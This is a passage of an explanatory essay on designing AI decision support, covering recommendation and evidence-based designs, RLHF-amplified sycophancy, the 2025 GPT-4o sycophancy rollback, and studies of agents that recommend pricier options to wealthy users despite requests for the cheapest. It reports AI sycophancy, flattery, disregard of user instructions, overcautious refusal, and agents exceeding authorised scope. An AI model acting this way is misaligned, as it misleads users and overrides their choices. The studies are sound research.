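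McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm less often give the recommendation that a decision maker has more to lose by rejecting, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. In one example, a judge sees one number between 0 and 1 and the algorithm receives another, with every value equally likely. The defendant reoffends exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge without help should jail the defendant when her number is above 0.5, and she will be wrong 25 per cent of the time.

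The table gives her error rate when the algorithm makes a recommendation in every case, based on whether its number is above 0.5, and when it makes one only if its number is in the top or bottom third.

| Judge | Recommendation in every case | No recommendation in the middle third |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the recommendation correctly | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Never overrules the recommendation | 25% | 13.9% |

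A judge who always follows the algorithm gains nothing if it makes a recommendation in every case, because she only replaces her own information with the algorithm's. She does much better if the algorithm makes no recommendation when its number is in the middle third, because she then uses her own number in the cases where the algorithm's is least informative. A judge who weighs recommendations correctly also benefits, because she can infer from a missing recommendation that the algorithm's number is in the middle, but she gains less.

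This is a model, and how much it matters depends on how reluctant people are to reject advice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. They also note that people may read a high risk score as a recommendation, so giving judges a score instead of a recommendation might not remove the pressure to follow advice.

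### Designing recommendations for people who will overrule some of them

In their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess tested whether a recommendation works better if its designer allows for the cases in which people will ignore it. They asked 1,083 people to make 25 hiring decisions each. Every applicant was either good or bad, and participants had a chance of a bonus for correct decisions.

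Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, but not the applicant's personality type (A to E). The algorithm was given the type instead of the role. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. An ideal reasoner given either the role or the type alone would be right 76 per cent of the time.

| Rule | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
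|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The predictive rule gives the best possible advice for someone who will always follow it. The complementary rule differs from it only for type E applicants. Most type E applicants are good, but only because some are engineers, and participants already knew that every engineer was good. Most of the other type E applicants are bad, so the complementary rule recommends rejecting type E and relies on participants to overrule it for engineers.

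Participants departed from the complementary rule in 25.6 per cent of decisions, compared with 19.7 per cent for the predictive rule, and made better decisions as a result. They also did better than the 76 per cent that any algorithm could have achieved alone. A company that chose between the two rules by how often people followed them would have picked the worse one.

The experiment also gives some support to withholding recommendations. People did better with the triage rule than with the predictive rule, which differs only in giving advice on types B and C. But removing advice on those types from the complementary rule produced no improvement. Withholding advice seems to have helped when the advice was poorly suited to what people knew, but not when it was already well designed.

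Participants saw exactly how their rule treated each personality type, along with a chart of all the applicants, so they had a full explanation of the algorithm as well as its recommendation. With complementary triage, an ideal reasoner would have got 24 of 25 decisions right (96 per cent), while real participants got 80.1 per cent right. McLaughlin and Spiess think the extra complexity of this rule may have made it harder to use.

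Unlike most advisers, the designers knew exactly what participants knew about each role. When a designer has only records of people's past decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest concentrating recommendations on cases where people tend to make mistakes. This assumes that people are more willing to take advice in those cases, which may not be true of someone who is confidently wrong. It also requires the designer to know which decisions were mistakes. In the hiring task, a mistake was hiring a bad applicant or rejecting a good one, but a patient who refuses a treatment that most people accept may just mind the side effects more.

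### Evidence for and against each option

Another approach is to give people evidence without recommending anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision support to be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

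Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option, and that an ordinary explanation makes this worse because it gives reasons for that option and against the others. If a doctor suspects a different disease from the one the system names, she learns the reasons against her idea but not what might support it. Miller intends his approach for decisions with medium or high stakes that people make infrequently, are accountable for and have time to think about.

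When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But people may like the idea of Prudence more than the work involved. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as requiring them to decide first. These methods slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least.

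Tests of his proposal have had mixed results so far. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants used six facts about a house to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels but no prediction. According to a summary in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), an experiment by Le and colleagues that compared these approaches found that evidence on every option improved decisions without slowing them.

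But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* reports an experiment with a different design that found no significant improvement. Participants made little use of the evidence and seemed to think about the decision in much the same way as people with conventional AI help. Removing the recommendation may therefore not be enough to make people weigh the reasons, even though it seemed to work in the nutrition experiments. The results may differ because a single sentence about avocados is much easier to use than evidence on several competing options.

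Measuring only accuracy can also hide important effects of how a system presents its help. Suppose 50 of 100 texts mention a theme. One reader finds 45 of them but also wrongly marks 25 of the others. Another finds only 25 and wrongly marks 5. Both classify 70 texts correctly, but the first is too ready to see the theme and the second too reluctant. This difference would matter a great deal to patients if the readers were looking for tumours in scans.

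*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured this readiness separately from people's ability to tell the cases apart. Its 290 British participants looked for themes with one of five kinds of help:

- no AI help
- a recommendation alone
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of the system's uncertainty
- a recommendation with the chance to explore other interpretations
- evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation

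This is one of the few experiments to include a recommendation alone, a recommendation with reasons, and evidence alone. Its main conclusion, stated in the paper's title, is that similar performance can hide a bias. Someone choosing between these kinds of help would therefore need to know how many mistakes people make with each, and which mistakes she most wants to avoid.

### Highlighting a few facts

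Evidence on every option can be too much to read, as can a full medical file or job application. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick out a few facts about each case and leave the decision to the person. A hiring manager might see the three most relevant lines of an application and no score. She can check those lines against the original and combine them with what she learned at the interview. The algorithm can't invent facts, but a designer whose aims differ from hers could still mislead her by choosing which facts to show.

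How well this works depends on how readers interpret the selection. Guo and Spiess call a reader naive if she takes the highlighted facts at face value and fills in the rest with her best guess. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those facts. If an application highlights good grades and doesn't mention work experience, a sophisticated manager may infer that the experience was unremarkable, while a naive one assumes it was roughly what she would expect from someone with those grades.

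Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily worse with naive readers than the best selection for naive readers. Finding the best selection for sophisticated readers can also take an impractical amount of computing. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers, since sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones with the same selection.

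Showing a naive reader more facts can make her estimate worse. Suppose a house has a loft conversion that adds £30,000 to its price and a busy road outside that takes £30,000 off. A buyer has time to read only one fact. If the algorithm shows her either one, her estimate will be £30,000 out, but if it shows her neither, she will assume the house is average and estimate its price correctly.

Guo and Spiess tried their method on data from about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. This seems possible only because the algorithm in their model sees the whole record, including the price, and can leave out true facts that would move the estimate away from the actual price.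 An algorithm that had to guess the price could not do this as reliably.

The readers in this exercise were simulated and knew exactly how the 44 characteristics of a home, including its price, tend to go together. A real buyer might know that a busy road lowers the price but not by how much. She would then need both a good selection of facts and an explanation of how they relate to the price.

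## Whose interests AI assistants and agents serve

The simulated home buyers all wanted an accurate price estimate, so the algorithm that chose facts for them had a clear goal. People ask AI assistants about jobs, savings and marriages, where the goal is less obvious. Aligned advice follows the decision maker's own preferences, but these are often based on mistakes, and people sometimes knowingly want things that are bad for them.

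### Present wishes, informed wishes and welfare

Suppose Marta, who is 61, tells her AI assistant to invest her savings of £60,000 in her brother's restaurant, which she believes is doing well. The assistant can read the accounts, which show that the restaurant will almost certainly close within a year. If Marta knew this, she would instead give her brother £15,000 to pay what he owes his staff, and accept a poorer retirement. Keeping all the money would be best for her own comfort and security.

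An assistant that follows her present wishes invests the £60,000. One that follows what she would want if she were informed advises her to give away £15,000, and one that serves her welfare, understood as comfort and security, advises her to keep everything. The advice to give away £15,000 is the aligned advice, because it applies her preferences to what the assistant knows.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone is what she would want herself to want if she saw her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser account. *Moral Realism*, from the same year, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want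 the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

The phrase "want herself to want" matters because an informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but would want his ignorant self to carry one. Marta's gift is a harder case for the theory, because she would give it for her brother's good rather than her own.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be informed in the way the theory requires. To compare two lives, the ideal adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lived one after the other, she would bring memories of the first into the second, so she could never know what it is like to be, for instance, an Amish person who is unaware of any other way of life. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories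 at the end, but Sobel sees no reason to trust her judgement after that. He also suggests that such an adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and think us better off dead.

Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information would change the adviser's character. If Marta had experienced every life open to her, she might no longer care about her brother in the same way. It is unclear why the wishes of such a different person should have any authority over the actual Marta.

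These are serious objections to a definition of someone's good, but they matter less for an assistant, because Marta needs to know only about the restaurant's accounts, not about every possible life. The assistant can also give her a short summary of the accounts. Once she has read it, her present wish is informed, and the assistant no longer has to guess what she would want if she knew what the accounts show.

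The assistant can show her what the gift would do to her pension. This doesn't remove the conflict between her generosity and her comfort, but it seems right to leave the choice to her. An assistant that refused to help with the gift would replace her view of a good life with its developer's, much as Watson for Oncology ranked every patient's treatments by disease-free survival.

### Training on approval

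Developers can't directly observe what users would want if they were informed, but they can easily find out whether users like a reply. Many train their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If Marta rates the assistant's reply right after reading it, she rates it long before the restaurant closes.

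Such training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when it does. In their idealised version, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward.

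Suppose a model starts by agreeing with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^β, so the trained model agrees 40 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 65 per cent with β = 2. If corrections score 1 point more instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent with β = 1.

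Whether training on approval makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on which replies the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and selected the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, and so optimised more strongly for approval, the selected replies agreed with the user's mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

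Training can reduce sycophancy even when raters slightly prefer agreement. Suppose a model can give one agreeing reply or ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction, which is unusually clear and kind, 99 per cent of the time. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the usual reward model measures preferences in log-odds, so the nine corrections each score 0.4 less than the agreeing reply and the tenth scores 4.6 more. The corrections score higher on average, so training reduces agreement. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy partly by producing better corrections.

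Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible, but they haven't tested how much of that behaviour it preserves in practice. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect such endorsements during training, which is difficult when a reply endorses a belief only by what it leaves out.

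In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also reports that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

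In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help in Marta's case, because a year later she would know that the restaurant had closed. It helps less when users never find out that the advice was bad, as when a patient never hears about the treatment she would have preferred.

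### How sycophancy affects decisions

Researchers mean different things by sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), studies have measured whether models agree with factual errors, endorse what users did in personal conflicts, support users' political views or fail to question how users frame a situation. A model may do some of these things but not others.

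Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. Eleven models endorsed these actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

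The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI system. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic system rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis in the study's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic system mentioned the other person or that person's point of view less often.

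An assistant can mislead people without stating anything false by leaving out evidence against their view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule for number sequences and thinks a narrow rule and a broad one are equally likely. Only one in ten of the sequences the broad rule allows also fits the narrow one. If she sees a sequence chosen at random from those the true rule allows, and it fits the narrow rule, her confidence in that rule should rise from 50 to 91 per cent, and to 99 per cent after a second such sequence. But an assistant that picks examples to match her guess would show her the same sequences even if the broad rule were true. In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the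 first and third rounds, a fairly small effect.

The main evidence that ordinary AI advice does little harm of this kind is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In their study, 1,510 American adults each did ten tasks from a set of 30, including investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for a few minutes with either an ordinary assistant or one prompted to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making a final choice.

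The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than they were with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

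This is probably because the assistant's other considerations included some that people had overlooked. An adviser with a known bias can still be worth hearing, just as the minister was better off with the agency head's vague claims about his budget than with no advice.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared two AI systems, so their experiment doesn't show that people would have judged their conflicts better with no assistant. In both studies, people who used the more sycophantic system stayed closer to the view it endorsed. The tasks may also differ in how much useful information an assistant can offer. It can supply facts about tax or investment that most users don't know, but it has only one side's account of a quarrel, so it can add little except agreement or doubt.

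Neither study measured whether people made better decisions by their own standards. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions to apologise, and an apology isn't always due. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, such as sharing money, the right choice depends on the person's values, so moving away from an initial leaning could be a mistake.

Competition would reduce sycophancy if users reliably preferred the more accurate assistant, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people rated a more accurate assistant less favourably. The study gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the model was right 82 per cent of the time if told to put accuracy first, 60 per cent with no special instructions and 9 per cent if told to be strongly sycophantic. The study then had 200 people discuss policy questions with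 a version of the model, and 198 others get feedback from one on emails they had written. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

The final emails didn't differ significantly in quality between versions, so there is no sign that the accurate version gave people worse help. A developer who judged the versions by user satisfaction would still have rejected it. But users don't seem to want unlimited agreement. They rated the strongly sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. Current systems may already agree with users about as much as users like.

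### Agents that infer the user's wealth

A sycophantic assistant gives users too much of what they seem to want. An agent acting for a user can also disregard her request because of something else it knows about her. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied agents that recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes after reading the user's profile or emails.

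The researchers invented 32 users, covering every combination of five characteristics with two values each, such as wealthy or in financial trouble, and in good health or chronically ill. All the users made the same requests, and each agent chose five recommendations from a fixed list of 200 options. They compared the average price of the recommendations for wealthy and poor users. Across 325,000 trials with 13 models, eight systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthy users.

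The table gives this gap for three of the models when they could consult the user's profile. The last column covers users who asked for the cheapest flight.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, cheapest requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |

The price gap between recommendations to wealthy and poor users is hard to judge when the users haven't mentioned price. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a more comfortable seat, and a good human assistant who knew her would take that into account, as Priyanshu and colleagues accept. But when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. Being wealthy is no reason to think a user means something different by "cheapest". The models also rarely mentioned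 weighing price against anything else, so users would have had no reason to object.

Hiding the financial part of the profile nearly closed the gap for flights, but hiding employment, health or neighbourhood left most of the gap and sometimes widened it. When the agents could read only the user's emails, the gap for flights was still about a third as large on average, and a user who wants help with her inbox would struggle to hide every sign of her income.

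Stating a maximum price worked much better than asking for the cheapest option. It brought the gap close to zero for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like the cap on the agency's budget, a price limit protects the user even if she doesn't know why the agent would spend more, but it doesn't ensure that the agent picks the best option below the limit.

The users were imaginary, nobody bought anything, and each test was a single request. The agents also could not earn a commission, so commercial pressure can't explain the gaps.

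Another experiment tested how agents choose for someone when they also have a competing objective. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, had five AI systems choose working hours for imaginary workers in 4,500 runs. Each option listed its income, the fatigue it would cause and a score. The systems chose the highest-scoring option every time when they were told to serve the worker faithfully. When the instructions contained conflicting objectives, Claude still mostly chose that option, while the other systems moved away from it in different directions. The systems' rankings also agreed much less with the intended scores when they were given only a formula for the score, and hardly at all when they were given only the underlying facts. Real users' options don't come with scores, so the perfect result in the first test is weak evidence of how well an agent would serve someone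 whose preferences it has to work out.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising gives the company behind an assistant a reason to favour some products over others. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang and colleagues put personalised product advertisements into a chatbot's replies. Their 179 participants had difficulty spotting them and preferred replies with hidden advertisements. User ratings would therefore be a poor safeguard against this kind of bias too.

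OpenAI and Anthropic announced opposite policies on advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in the United States for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. In February, Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

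Keeping advertisements separate from answers deals with the problem that Tang and colleagues studied, if the company keeps its promise. A user can't check this from a single answer, since an honest recommendation and a paid one may look the same. An auditor could check by comparing many answers about the products of advertisers and non-advertisers. Separate advertisements still give the company a reason to keep people talking to the assistant. This may conflict with giving them useful advice if people return more often to a system that takes their side.

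### Sharing the user's reasons or the decision

One assistant might advise Marta to make the gift for the same reason she would, concern for her brother, while another might advise it because it would improve her reputation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people care about this difference. Its 121 participants from the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas.

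In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant's answers put caring for others above achievement, the researchers took the party to be the option that her values favoured. She saw three pieces of advice:

- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
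- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. They chose it 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision and 29 per cent for the one that shared only their decision.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when someone defends it in terms they accept. This would make sense for advice, because users can find the reasons useful even if they reject the recommendation. But the questionnaire may also not have predicted correctly what some participants wanted to do. For example, someone who cares about her friends may still prefer to stay at home before an important presentation, in which case the adviser meant to disagree with her actually agreed with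 her.

The participants then imagined using the advisers for new tasks, and could refuse all the advisers. They did so in 12 per cent of cases when asked whom they would consult, in 27 per cent when the adviser would draft a message for them to review, and in 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable, because both used the same six tasks, which included responding to an apology and screening job candidates, while drafting used different ones.

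In these tasks, participants also no longer preferred the adviser that gave the right reasons but made the other decision, and no adviser was a clear favourite. That fits the difference between advice and delegation, since a user who lets an agent act gets its decision whether or not she likes its reasons. But participants also had less information, because they couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

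All the tasks were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of a message that an AI system had sent. The study also measured which adviser people preferred, not whether any adviser led to better decisions. Hearing the other side may help people who prefer it make better choices, or they may enjoy the argument and then do what they had already planned.

### What the person has to be able to judge

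If neither users' ratings nor their preferences between advisers reliably identify the assistant that serves them best, users need an arrangement that lets them judge for themselves what matters. What they have to judge depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Approving each recommended action | Whether this action is good enough |
| Receiving predictions of consequences | Which consequences matter, and how much |
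| Learning from the model's internals | Whether what she has learned is true outside the cases she studied |
| Delegating a bounded task | Whether she could accept the worst result within the bounds, and whether the bounds will hold |

Approving actions is easy when the user can recognise a good action that she couldn't have found herself, such as booking a flight that is cheap and arrives on time. It is harder when an action's effects are hidden or there are too many actions to review. If an agent proposes 500 actions a day, 1 per cent of them are harmful and the user catches 80 per cent of those, an average of one harmful action a day still gets through. The agent's stated reasons are of limited help, because they may not be what produced the action.

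Predictions let people weigh the consequences themselves, as the probability of success did for patients with different attitudes to side effects. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building AI systems around predictions. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Marta could ask it how likely the restaurant is to close, and it would have no stake in what she did next. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

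Marta would still have to ask the right questions. If she asked only whether the restaurant would close, she might never learn that her brother owed his staff money. She would also have to trust the predictions, although they would be easier to check than a recommendation, since she could compare them with what happened.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the predicted probability of harm is too high. Somebody then has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, which are matters of preference, not prediction. A limit on each action may also allow too much risk overall. If the limit is 1 per cent, an agent could take a thousand actions that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, and cause harm about five times.

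Long before this proposal, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete systems that only answer questions, because agents act without waiting for people and can learn by choosing what to try. Anyone with a good predictor could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. These are strong reasons to doubt that companies will stop at prediction, but they don't show that predictions would serve a user like Marta worse. The guardrail is also meant for a world that already has agents.

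A person can also try to learn what a model knows by studying its internal workings. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then got better at solving positions of that kind. A person who learns this way can apply her own preferences to what she now understands, which is the best case for explaining. But the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and chess offers a clear test of whether a move was good, which a minister who extracted a concept from a model of the economy would not have.

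Delegating a bounded task requires the least understanding from the person, but it fails if the agent can go beyond the task. Even an accurate, well-meaning agent would be unsuitable for bounded tasks if it did not reliably stay within the scope its user authorised, because the user would have accepted only the risks within that scope.

Limits are more dependable if something other than the agent enforces them. Marta could tell her agent to send her brother no more than £15,000, or she could put £15,000 in a separate account and give the agent access to nothing else. With the separate account, she only has to judge whether she could bear to lose £15,000, not how the agent will interpret her instruction.
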